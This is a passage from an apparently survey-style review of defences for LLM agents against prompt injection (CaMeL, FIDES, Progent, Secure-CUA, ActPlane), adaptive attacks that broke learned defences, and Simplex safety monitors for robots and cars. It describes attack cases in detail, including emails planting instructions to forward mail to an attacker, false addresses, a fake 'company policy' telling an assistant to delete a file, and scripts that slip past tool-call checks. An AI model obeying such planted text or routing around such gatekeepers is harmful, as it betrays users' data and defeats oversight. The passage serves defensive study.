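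To show that a learned component made an attack possible, researchers also have to try the attack on a system without one. Schuster and colleagues did this for BAO and the PGM-index, and the leak largely disappeared. They compared their attack on ALEX only with ordinary use of ALEX, so the case that a B-tree would resist it rests on the B-tree's proven limits. That argument is strong, because a B-tree's memory grows in proportion to the number of keys, whichever keys an attacker chooses.

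The studies of log-reading assistants include no such comparison. Without the assistant, a fixed script might restart a service when errors pile up, or an engineer might read the log. An attacker could still trigger the script by causing errors, but the script can't follow advice hidden in a user name. An engineer might believe the false explanation, but none of the three studies tested this.

Systems without learning also have weaknesses. Schuster and colleagues cite Crosby and Wallach, who observed in 2003 that attackers can make many common data structures run very slowly because designers had optimised them for average use. They also cite an attack that recovers keys from a B-tree by inserting new ones and detecting when nodes split. For about twenty years, attackers have used timing to extract secrets from processor caches. Caches adapt to recently used data, and Schuster and colleagues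 regard them as an early form of learned system.

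## Tests of gatekeepers around language-model agents

The log-reading assistants could be influenced by text that strangers had typed. The same weakness does more harm in an agent that can send email, move money or change files, so researchers have built several kinds of gatekeeper to contain it.

### Prompt injection in one example

Suppose a user tells an assistant to email a draft contract to the address in Bob's latest message. The assistant is a language model that software runs in a loop. The software sends the model the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and a list of tools. The model responds with a tool call, such as a search for Bob's messages. The software runs the call, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. The loop repeats until the model writes a final reply instead of another tool call.

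The model needs the address in Bob's message, so the message has to go into the same text as the user's request. Suppose the message quotes a stranger's email saying that the assistant must first forward the user's last 20 emails to Eve. The model may do so and then send Bob the contract. The user gets the expected result and may notice nothing. This is prompt injection, often called "indirect" because the attacker never talks to the assistant.

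The stranger could also give Eve's address as Bob's new one, which plants a false fact rather than an instruction. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) treats this kind of data injection as a separate attack from prompt injection. The difference matters because some gatekeepers stop the planted instruction but let the false address through.

The model cannot reliably identify who wrote each passage in its input. Bhattarai and Vu (2026) argue in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* that the software joins instructions and documents into one sequence, and that any marker labeling the operator's text is itself text that an attacker can copy. Databases once had a similar flaw, which let attackers run commands by typing them into web forms. Programmers fixed it by sending commands and values to the database separately.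 Several gatekeepers for agents use the same approach and keep the record of who wrote what outside the model.

### A planner that never reads the message

One design, which the programmer Simon Willison described in 2023 as the "Dual LLM" pattern, divides the work between two copies of a model. The planner receives the user's request and can call tools, but it never receives text from outsiders. The reader receives that text but has no tools. Ordinary software carries data between them and shows the planner only a name for each item. The contract request would run like this:

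1. The planner searches for Bob's latest message, and the software stores the result as "message 1".
2. The planner asks the reader to find an email address in message 1, and the software stores the answer as "address 1".
3. The planner fetches the contract and calls the email tool with "address 1" as the recipient.
4. The software replaces the name with the stored address and sends the email.

The planted instruction now reaches only the reader, which can't forward anything. But the false address still works, because the reader returns Eve's address and the software sends her the contract.

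The trusted part consists of the software that carries the data, the tools, the planner and everything the planner reads. Brauchler's *Analyzing Secure AI Architectures* draws on attacks that the security firm NCC Group has carried out on clients' AI applications. Brauchler warns that the planner is a single point of failure, because an attacker who controls any text that reaches it controls every tool. He allows some outside data through if it has a safe type, such as a whole number for a suggested quantity. A poisoned product description can then cause a wrong quantity but can't give the planner orders. Fixed code has to check the type, because an attacker could also manipulate a model that did the checking.

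### CaMeL: a record of where each value came from

The false address gets through because the software keeps no record of where the address came from. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), adds that record. The planner writes the whole plan in advance as a short program, using only the user's request. A restricted interpreter then runs the program. The interpreter tracks the origin of every value and checks a policy before each tool call, according to *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026).

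In the contract example, the interpreter would record that the address came from Bob's message. A suitable policy might allow an email only if the recipient already has permission to read the attachment. Eve has no such permission, so the interpreter would block the email to her. It would also block the legitimate email to Bob if he lacked permission, unless the user approved it.

The interpreter enforces the policy even if the planner writes a bad program. The planner is therefore outside the trusted computing base for that policy, which consists of the interpreter, the tools, the written rules and the records of origin and permission. The user still has to trust the planner to carry out the request sensibly. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) see a further advantage in writing plans as code, which is that standard program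 analysis can be applied to them. They add that the approach assumes tools with clear meanings, such as "send email" rather than "click at this point on the screen".

### FIDES: labels that spread

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design that labels data in a similar way but lets the planner choose one step at a time. Each item has an integrity label, which marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it. Anything made from several items carries the restrictions of all of them. If Ana, Bob and Chen may read one document, and Bob, Chen and Dev may read another, only Bob and Chen may read a summary of both. The summary is untrusted if either document is untrusted.

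When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores the data in a variable and gives the planner its name. The planner may open the variable, but the whole conversation then takes on the stricter label, and later tool calls may break the policy. Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies:

- An action with consequences may go ahead only if trusted data determined the choice of tool and all its inputs.
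- Information may go only to people who are allowed to read it.

The integrity policy blocks both attacks in the contract example, but it also blocks the legitimate email, because Bob's real address comes from an untrusted message too. An operator could instead require that the choice of tool be trusted and that the recipient have permission to read the contract. This policy blocks the planted instruction and Eve's address, and lets the contract go to Bob if he has permission.

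FIDES can also restrict the form of the reader's answers. For example, the planner needs only a yes or no to determine whether an email contains a meeting request. Such an answer carries at most one bit, so a policy may let it influence an action even though it comes from untrusted text. The bits add up over many queries, however. Costa and colleagues did not include this feature in their benchmark tests.

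The labels stop an agent from directly copying a secret into a public channel, but the agent can still leak information through its choice of which tool to call next. Lampson described this kind of leak through permitted choices. Costa and colleagues accept such leaks because blocking them would forbid nearly every publicly visible action after the agent had read anything confidential.

The trusted part includes the software that runs the loop, the policies, the labels, and the code that labels each result. Costa and colleagues also assume that the user's message, the standing instructions and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, and that nobody has tampered with the model.

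### Progent: least privilege for each task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent unchanged and checks every tool call against a list of rules. A rule might allow the email tool only when the recipient is Bob's known address. The checker blocks any call that no rule allows. The aim is least privilege, which means the agent gets only the permissions its current task requires.

Few users would write such rules for every request, so a language model writes them from the request before the agent has read anything untrusted. As the agent learns more, the model proposes changes. A solver, a program that settles questions of logic, then checks whether the new rules allow any call that the old ones did not. If so, the change needs the user's approval, given directly or through a setting. Otherwise it takes effect at once, because it cannot add to the set of permitted calls.

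The contract request is hard for this design to handle because it doesn't contain Bob's address. The model might start with rules that forbid email and, after the agent has read Bob's message, propose to allow email to the address in it. The approver then has to know whether that address is really Bob's. Alternatively, the model might start by allowing email to anyone and later narrow the rule to the address in the message. Narrowing a rule needs no approval, so if the address is Eve's, she gets the contract even though the design's guarantee holds.

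The trusted part contains the rule checker, the solver, any permanent rules from the operator, the model that writes the first set of rules, and the person or program that approves extensions. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that text planted in a tool's output may lead the model to loosen the rules. The solver guards against this only if the approver sometimes refuses extensions.

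| Design | Planted instruction | False address | Main trusted components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner and reader | Fails | Succeeds | Software between the two models; tools; planner and everything it reads |
| CaMeL | Fails | Fails if the policy restricts recipients | Interpreter; tools; policies; records of origin and permission |
| FIDES | Fails | Fails if the policy restricts recipients | Control loop; policies; labels and the code that attaches them |
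| Progent | Fails if the rules exclude the call | Fails only if the rules contain the right address | Rule checker; solver; permanent rules; model that writes the first rules; approver |

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark with four simulated settings: an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack. The version that Costa and colleagues used has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or booking a hotel, and 36 attacker's tasks, such as sending money to the attacker. The test software pairs each user task with every attacker's task in the same setting and plants the attack in data that the agent's tools return. Short programs then check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it completed the attacker's.

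Costa and colleagues ran each system five times with GPT-4o. The table gives the number of successful attacks and the percentage of user tasks completed in runs without an attack.

| System | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no defence | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
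| FIDES without policies | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES with policies | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The policies stopped the attacks, and the variables let the agent complete some of the tasks that the policies would otherwise have prevented. FIDES with policies still completed far fewer tasks than the undefended agent, averaging 50% against 84% over the four settings. The paper's headline figure, that FIDES completes 8% more tasks, compares it with an ordinary agent under the same policies. Under attack, the undefended agent's average falls to 72% while FIDES stays at about 50%, so the gap between them narrows.

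Some of the lost tasks failed because GPT-4o confused variable names or opened data it didn't need. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, so today's models would probably lose fewer tasks for these reasons. Other tasks were blocked by design. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and a policy that treats the file as untrusted has to block the payment whichever model reads it.

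The zeros in the table also depend on what counts as a successful attack. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with policies. Costa and colleagues inspected these by hand and removed those in which a policy had blocked the action, a policy had allowed it, or the attack had only changed some text. No attack broke the policies, but an attacker could still achieve a goal that the policies did not forbid.

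Shi and colleagues also used GPT-4o on AgentDojo, where Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools.

In these tests, Shi and colleagues set the approver to accept every extension of the rules, to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% rate therefore depended on the language model writing good rules, not on the solver's guarantee. The model's first set of rules alone cut the rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first rules and every extension, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the proposed changes were extensions, so review needn't take much of a user's time.

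Progent seems to prevent far fewer tasks from being completed than FIDES does, but the two studies configured their defences differently. In the FIDES study, Costa and colleagues applied the same three general policies to every task and treated as untrusted every field that any attack in the benchmark used. Progent's rules were specific to each request, and the careless approver never stopped a legitimate task. Both main tests used standard attack texts that were not written to fool the model that writes Progent's rules.

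### Agents that use a screen

Many agents look at a picture of the screen and then click and type, as a person would, instead of calling a tool such as "send email". This gives attackers a new target, the step in which a model works out where to click. Choudhary and colleagues attacked that step in CaMeL-CUA, a version of CaMeL for computer use. The task was to upvote a particular post on a discussion site. They planted content on the page that led the vision model to return the position of another post's downvote button. The agent clicked that button in four of five runs, even though the program that CaMeL-CUA had written in advance ran as planned.

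Their own design, Secure-CUA, keeps outsiders' content away from that step as well. If the user asks it to copy the address from Bob's message into a recipient field, it works as follows:

1. A browser extension covers every region that outsiders can write in with a labelled placeholder.
2. The planner looks at the masked screen and writes a short program for the next action only. The program asks for the address in Bob's message and types it into the recipient field.
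3. An isolated model reads the message and returns the address, which the planner never receives.
4. Another model finds the recipient field on the masked screen.
5. Ordinary software checks that the agent may type there, and types the address.

The stranger's text can affect what the agent types but not which field it types into. A false address still ends up there unless the operator adds a policy on recipients.

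Choudhary and colleagues treat the user's instruction, the application's own buttons and labels, the agent's software and model weights, and the browser and operating system as trusted. Their design also depends on rules they wrote by hand to decide which regions to mask. If a rule misses a comment box, the text in that box reaches the planner unmasked.

The test of Secure-CUA used 400 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites, with three recent models and five runs of each task, or 6,000 runs in all. Secure-CUA completed 53.55% of the tasks, an ordinary agent 55.12% and CaMeL-CUA 13.17%. The difference between Secure-CUA and the ordinary agent varied widely. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Secure-CUA was 20.4 percentage points ahead on a shop's administration pages, but in one of the tests with Claude Opus 5 it was 13.4 points behind. Secure-CUA took about three times as long as the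 ordinary agent and used 10.3% more tokens.

CaMeL-CUA must write its whole program before it sees a page, while Secure-CUA writes a new program for every action, which helps it adapt to what is on the screen. The comparison is a little unfair because CaMeL-CUA planned with GPT-5, an older model. None of the 6,000 runs included an attack. They show that masking reduces performance only slightly, but the claim that it is secure depends on a proof and on the assumption that the masks cover everything an attacker can write.

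### Enforcement in the operating system

A gatekeeper that checks tool calls doesn't check what a program does once a tool runs it. Suppose the assistant writes a script that uploads the contract to Eve's server, and then calls the permitted tool "run script". The gatekeeper checks the call but not the upload, so it fails Anderson's requirement that the mechanism always be invoked.

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) moves the check into the operating system's kernel, which handles every program's requests to open files, start other programs and use the network. ActPlane labels these objects and spreads the labels much as FIDES does. A process that reads the contract gets the contract's label, and so does any file it writes or program it starts. A rule can then block a network connection from any process with that label, however many scripts lie between the process and the contract.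 Rules can also depend on the order of events, for example by forbidding a programmer's agent to save a change to the project's history until the tests have passed.

The operator loads the main rules before the agent starts, and the agent can add stricter rules but can't weaken the operator's. Zheng and colleagues include the kernel component and the operator's rules in the trusted part, but not the compiler that translates rules into the kernel's format. That boundary looks too narrow, because the operator's rules also pass through the compiler and a bug in it could weaken them.

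To compare defences, Zheng and colleagues took 38 rules from real software projects and had an agent produce five recorded runs for each, three that broke the rule and two that obeyed it. Some violations were direct, and others used a script or a harmless-looking file. Each defence intervened where it detected a problem, and the agent could then correct itself. A language model judged the outcomes.

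| Defence | Violations detected and corrected, of 114 | Obedient runs wrongly disturbed, of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that screens each tool call | 44 | 28 |
| Fixed text patterns on tool calls | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 |

The defences that operate on tool calls caught almost nothing when the agent hid the forbidden step inside another file. ActPlane without explanations scored low because a violation counts as corrected only if the agent then complied. This version detected 75% of the violations, about as many as the full system, but it gave the agent only a bare error message, and the agent seldom found a permitted way to proceed. These runs tested obedience to project rules, not resistance to an attacker, and FIDES was designed for a different problem.

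Zheng and colleagues also tried ActPlane on 361 tasks that asked an agent to do something harmful, such as copying passwords out of a system. Without ActPlane, the agent did harm in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped 78 of these. In the other 28, the harm lay in a chat message or a file's contents, or took place inside another service, where the kernel component couldn't observe it. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. The checks slowed the agent's work by 1.9%, and a heavy software build with 100 rules by up to 8.4%.

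### The case for learned defences

With a fixed gatekeeper, somebody must decide in advance what an agent may do and whose text it may trust. The other approach is to leave both judgements to a model. Either a learned guard reads each incoming text and flags likely injections, or the developer trains the agent's own model on many examples of planted instructions until it learns to ignore them.

This approach suits tasks that no rule anticipates. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a summary of one entry in a list of software faults. The entry includes a note that it depends on another. A good assistant reads that one too, and so changes its plan because of text it found during the task. Tool manuals also contain instructions that the agent ought to follow. Whether such text is helpful or harmful depends on its source and on how far it changes the task, and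 a capable model can weigh both. A rule that treats all outside text as untrusted blocks helpful instructions as well as attacks.

A model that could reliably make this distinction would recover most of what FIDES lost. Costa and colleagues classify about 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks as ones where the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent reads. Nobody would have to label data or write masking rules either. Costa and colleagues could tell which fields to distrust from where the benchmark's attacks appear, but an operator has no such list. Learned defences also cover the agent's written answers, which rules on tool calls do not cover.

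Some of these models do well in ordinary tests. In Shi and colleagues' runs on AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time against GPT-4o, but 6.8% against Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.8% against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injection. Neither of the latter two had any other defence. The separate detectors did much worse, missing many attacks and flagging many harmless texts.

### Adaptive attacks on learned defences

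Those figures come from fixed sets of attack texts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapt to them. The researchers, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used four methods. Three were automatic: following the model's gradients, which show how a small change in the input would affect the output; training another language model to write attacks by rewarding it for success; and an evolutionary search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the most promising texts. The fourth was a public competition with more than 500 participants. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they expected to work best, and they did not tightly limit computing time.

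| Defence | How it works | Success of the automatic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Special markers set trusted text apart | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | The software repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on planted instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector screens the text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate detector screens the text | 71% |
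| MELON | A second run without the user's request; the same tool calls in both runs signal an attack | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of the benchmark's standard attacks, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2%. The successful texts often looked like ordinary office business. In one, a new company policy required the assistant to log every calendar change by deleting a certain file. A detector that flags sentences like that will also flag many legitimate ones. Attacks on models trained to resist injection often imitated the operator's standing instructions, as one would expect from Bhattarai and Vu's argument about copied markers.

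On a subset of the tests, the automatic search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors together broke every case.

These rates come from tests in which the attacker could try repeatedly, so they don't measure the chance that a single malicious email works. When attacking the detectors, the attacker also received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. Someone who writes to a stranger's assistant usually gets less feedback, though an attacker can practise on a copy if the defence is public. The defences date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may resist better. But a low success rate for standard attacks is poor evidence that they do, since most of these defences had low rates before Nasr and colleagues broke them.

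An operator who relies on such a model alone makes it part of the trusted computing base, where even rare errors matter because attackers look for them. Bhattarai and Vu argue that training alone can never guarantee the separation of instructions from data. They prove only that some attack has a nonzero chance of success, which may be very small, so the measured failures are stronger evidence.

Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unskilled attackers. Learned defences also combine well with fixed ones. When Shi and colleagues added Progent, the success rate of the standard attacks fell from 6.8% to 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 4.8% to 0.3% for Meta-SecAlign-70B.

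### Attacks on fixed gatekeepers

Fixed gatekeepers have been tested much less against adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, none of which was a fixed gatekeeper, and Costa and colleagues used AgentDojo's standard attacks. Shi and colleagues tried an adaptive attack that exploits users who approve the wrong extensions, and report that Progent still reduced the attack's success substantially. The attack on CaMeL-CUA covered one task and five runs.

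Rewording a message can't change the decision of a rule that doesn't depend on the message's wording, so an adaptive attacker has to look for a false assumption instead. CaMeL-CUA assumed that a vision model would find the right button, and defences on tool calls assume that every action is a tool call. Both assumptions failed even though the checking code had no fault. An attacker is also likely to target labels. If an operator marks a shared folder as trusted and a contractor can write to it, the planner receives the contractor's text as fully trusted input.

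### What fixed rules leave out

Some attacks work even when every assumption holds, because the policy permits them. If Eve has taken over Bob's email account and asks for the contract to be sent to a colleague who is allowed to read it, every label is correct and the policy allows the email. The reader can also return a value that is of the permitted kind but harmful. Costa and colleagues mention an email whose hidden text makes the reader produce an empty summary, which the agent then sends to the right person. Allowing only trusted text in message bodies would prevent this, but the agent could then never send a summary of an untrusted email. Operators can limit the damage by capping amounts or restricting recipients to a known list, but some fields can't be checked this way.

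An agent can also do harm without taking any forbidden action. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that persuade an agent to prefer the attacker's product among several valid options, because the agent is permitted to buy any of them. They also exclude attacks on the text of the agent's answers. In the hospital, a line planted in a referral letter might lead an assistant to leave an allergy out of its summary. The doctor who reads that summary could then harm the patient, even though the assistant opened only records it was allowed to open and sent nothing to anyone.

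The hardest tasks for a fixed gatekeeper are those in which untrusted text has to determine the plan. For example, a user might ask an agent to complete today's items in a to-do list that colleagues can edit. FIDES partly solves this by having the model that reads the text pick from a fixed menu of actions, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding an email. An attacker who controls the text can then choose an item from the menu but can't add one. This works if the operator can list the likely actions and none of them is dangerous by itself. The operator can't write such a menu for a request to read a file and do whatever it says, so they have to refuse the request, ask the user to approve each step, or trust the model.

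## Tests of monitors and fallbacks around learned controllers

A list of permitted actions does little to keep a vehicle safe when a learned adviser drives it, because the safety of a command depends on the vehicle's position and speed. Driving at full speed is harmless in an empty corridor but causes a crash two metres from a wall. Engineers therefore use a monitor, which must switch to the fallback while the fallback can still keep the vehicle safe.

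### The Simplex architecture

Most of these monitors follow the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered for control systems. According to Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update controllers while the machines were running. It has three components:

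- The high-performance controller does the job well, but nobody can guarantee that it is safe. In the systems described here it is the learned adviser.
- The safe controller is the fallback. It is simple enough to analyse, and may do no more than brake.
- The monitor chooses which of the two controls the machine.

The monitor's choice depends on the set of recoverable states, from which the safe controller can still keep the machine out of danger. In each control cycle:

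1. Sensors measure the state of the machine, such as its position and speed.
2. The adviser proposes a command.
3. The monitor predicts the state one cycle later if the command takes effect.
4. If that state is recoverable, the command goes through.
5. If it isn't, the safe controller takes over at once, while the present state is still recoverable.
6. When the machine is well inside the recoverable set, the monitor gives control back to the adviser.

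If the machine starts in a recoverable state, each cycle leaves it in a recoverable state, so by induction it stays safe. This argument holds regardless of the adviser's quality, but it depends on the sensors, the prediction, the safe controller, the brakes, the estimate of which states are recoverable, and the adviser having no other path to the motors. All of these are in the trusted part.

### When to brake

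A rover like one that Nesti and colleagues tested has a top speed of 3 m/s and a monitor that runs every 0.1 seconds. If we assume its brakes slow it by 2 m/s every second, its stopping distance from top speed is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 9 / 4 = 2.25 m. It may travel another 0.3 m if the monitor leaves the adviser in control until the next check, so the monitor must switch as soon as a wall is less than 2.55 m away.

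When the rover is 2.60 m from the wall, the adviser can keep control, because the next check comes at 2.30 m and the fallback can still stop the rover 5 cm from the wall if it brakes then. At 2.50 m the fallback has to brake immediately, because waiting one more cycle would leave 2.20 m and the rover would hit the wall at about 0.45 m/s.

The monitor must also allow for the adviser's next command. At 1.5 m/s the rover needs only 0.56 m to stop. But if the adviser commands full acceleration and the rover gains 0.2 m/s in one cycle, it travels 0.16 m during that cycle and then needs another 0.72 m to stop, so the monitor must switch at 0.88 m. A monitor that reads the proposed command needs this margin only when the command is to accelerate, while one that measures only the present speed must always apply it.

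If the floor is slippery and the brakes are half as strong, a monitor that still switches at 2.50 m lets the rover hit the wall at 2 m/s. The safe distance is now 4.80 m. If the engineers use that figure on every floor, the monitor takes control 2.25 m earlier than necessary on dry ones, and in a small building the adviser would seldom get to drive at top speed. Every design of this kind must trade accidents against needless interventions.

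### Tests on a pendulum and two robots

Nesti and colleagues built the architecture around two real machines. The first was a pendulum that a motor balances upright on a rotating arm. A small neural network controlled the motor, with a standard controller as the fallback. They approximated the recoverable set with an ellipsoid, which gives each state an "instability index" that is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the set. The monitor switched to the fallback when the index reached 1 and returned control to the network only when the index had dropped to 0.1. The gap between the thresholds prevents rapid switching between the controllers.

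When they pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability, and the monitor switched in time for the fallback to restore balance. However, they left out the prediction in step 3 because the computer had too little time for it. They argue that the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true recoverable set, so the fallback can still recover from a state slightly outside it. To check this, they simulated starts from points on the edge of the ellipsoid, varying the pendulum's parameters by 5%, and the fallback recovered every time. They note that such sampling can't rule out failures.

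The second machine was the rover, which drove itself along a 20-metre corridor using laser distance measurements (lidar). Its monitor used three zones around it. An obstacle in the outer zone limited the speed to 1.5 m/s, one in the middle zone limited it to 1 m/s, and one in the inner zone stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue. In one test the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, and the monitor ordered a stop within 0.1 seconds. In another they imitated an attacker by doubling the network's speed commands. The rover wandered more than usual, but the monitor slowed it near the walls and it finished the course without a collision.

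These are demonstrations, and the paper gives no rate of failures or needless stops over many runs. The researchers kept the side zones small because the corridor was only about two metres wide, and larger zones would have caused many false stops.

The two machines also differ in how much of their software has to be trusted. In both, a hypervisor, software that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines, kept the network away from the motors. The pendulum's safe side ran a small real-time operating system, while the rover's ran a version of Linux, a robotics software package and ready-made drivers from the manufacturers, all of which could send commands to the motors or alter the distance readings. The rover's trusted software therefore included a whole general-purpose operating system, even though its monitor's rules were simple. The researchers mention that the robotics software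 sometimes behaved unexpectedly.

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) try to reduce needless switches to the fallback by enlarging the recoverable set. Their robot follows a path and must stay within 1 m of it. Whether the fallback can bring a straying robot back depends on which way and how sharply the path bends. A set of states that are recoverable on every possible bend is safe but small, so they compute a separate set in advance for each narrow range of curvature, and the monitor uses only the sets that apply to the stretch ahead. They also provide several fallbacks with different settings, and the adviser keeps control if any of them could still recover the robot.

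The system stayed safe under injected faults, both in simulation and on a real robot whose learned controller had been trained by imitation. The monitor's decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the control cycle. However, the monitor also has to trust the robot's estimate of the curvature ahead, and it uses the wrong set if that estimate is wrong.

Jäger and colleagues chose Simplex over two alternatives. A safety filter changes each unsafe command as little as possible instead of handing over control, but near the edge of the safe set it can switch on and off rapidly and wear out the motors. A blended controller mixes both controllers' commands, but two safe responses can cancel each other out, as when one steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right.

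### What a car's monitor can detect

The pendulum's monitor needs two angles and their rates of change, which simple sensors supply. A car's monitor needs to know where the obstacles are, which is the difficulty Bloomfield and Rushby described. If the car's neural network misses a parked lorry, a monitor that relies on the same network will miss it too. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose a Simplex layer for vehicles and drones that use large general-purpose models. Sensor data would first be turned into an explicit description of the scene. They accept that errors in perception will carry over into the description.

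Perception Simplex, a 2024 design for self-driving cars, has a monitor that doesn't rely on a neural network. The monitor uses a conventional geometric algorithm on lidar data to detect whether something is there, without identifying it. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) states that the algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the settings. For example, if k is 0.02 and b is 0.2 m, the algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle 0.6 m high within 20 m. A car that can brake at 5 m/s² can stop in that distance from about 14 m/s, or 50 km/h, ignoring reaction time. The guarantee ensures that the car can stop in time only up to that speed, and a lower obstacle would require a lower speed.

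When the monitor finds a critical obstacle that the network has missed, it brings the car to a full stop. But geometry alone doesn't show which lane the obstacle is in, so the car may stop for something it would have passed safely.

Synergistic Simplex reduces these stops by letting the two sides share information. The monitor sends information about the missed obstacle to the learned planner, which can propose a new route, and the car follows that route only if it passes the same safety check. The monitor also gets lane positions from the neural network, so it can brake for an obstacle in the car's own lane, release the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignore anything further away.

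Bansal and colleagues tested the lane information in a driving simulator. They imitated a missed obstacle by recording the network's commands on an empty road and replaying them with an obstacle present. Each system drove ten times in each situation.

| System | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane | Average time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
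| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane information only | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

Both monitors prevented every collision. Perception Simplex made an unnecessary stop in nine of the ten runs past a harmless obstacle, and adding lane information reduced this to three. In a different simulator, the researchers tested the link that lets the planner try again after missing an obstacle in the car's lane, and the car completed 29 of 39 routes. They haven't yet run both links in one system.

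The guarantee assumes that obstacles either stay still or move away from the car, and that the sensors work. The simulated roads had no other traffic and perfect weather. These conditions exclude most city driving, where pedestrians step into the road.

### Using a learned output inside the monitor

A monitor that takes lane positions from a neural network breaks the usual rule that a monitor must not depend on the component it checks. Bansal and colleagues prove that the monitor may still use a learned output if that output and the obstacle detector don't depend on each other. It may not use an output that the detector also relies on, such as a cleaned-up camera image, because one fault could then disable both the monitor and the detector.

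If only the obstacle detector fails, the proof shows that the car is as safe as before. If lane detection fails too, the new design is riskier than Perception Simplex. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane error causes an accident directly, f₂ the chance that a missed obstacle does, and f₃ the chance that a lane error misleads the monitor. When both detectors fail, the probability of an accident is:

- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ with no monitor;
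- f₁ with Perception Simplex;
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with Synergistic Simplex.

With made-up values of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5, these come to 0.93, 0.30 and about 0.62. Using the lane information removes about half of the protection Perception Simplex provided in this situation.

Bansal and colleagues reply that neither design guarantees anything when lane detection fails, and that a car needs correct lane positions to drive safely anyway, just as it needs working brakes. This fairly describes what the guarantee covers, but brakes, unlike a learned lane detector, are simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, lane positions and obstacle detections both came from one end-to-end driving model with the same camera and lidar inputs. Neither output feeds into the other, as the proof requires, but a strange scene or a deliberately painted road could still cause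 errors in both. The trusted part of the system therefore includes the learned lane detector, and the monitor is not the nearly perfect second channel that Littlewood and Rushby's reliability argument depends on.

### Checking maintenance advice against wear

Some monitors can rely on physics that no attacker can change. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) applies this idea to maintaining machines such as jet engines. A neural network reads 30 cycles of sensor data and predicts how many more cycles the engine will last. A language model then reads the prediction and the relevant manuals, and orders immediate maintenance, an inspection or no action. An attacker can distort the sensor readings or plant text in a manual, perhaps to ground a healthy engine or, worse, keep a failing one in service.

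An engine's remaining life never goes up, and it falls by at most one cycle per cycle of use. If the network predicted 80 remaining cycles ten cycles ago, it should now predict about 70, and a sudden 20 or 110 is suspicious. ConfGuard subtracts the cycles used since each of the last 30 accepted predictions, takes the median of the results, and refers the case to a person if the new prediction is too far from that median. The researchers set the tolerance by running the monitor on the full histories of unattacked engines, so that on average it would refer at most 5% of an engine's predictions. This calibration needs at least 19 engines, and the rate for a particular engine can exceed the average.

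One test compared the wear check with a fixed range of plausible values, using 10,196 predictions of engine life for 100 simulated engines. With the fixed range, an attacker who knew the monitor's limits and stayed within them could cause a false alarm on 52.9% of the predictions for healthy engines and hide 15.1% of approaching failures. With the wear check, these figures fell to 4.6% and zero. The fixed range missed these failures because raising a failing engine's predicted life makes the number look more normal. The wear check referred 2.7% of unattacked predictions to a person.

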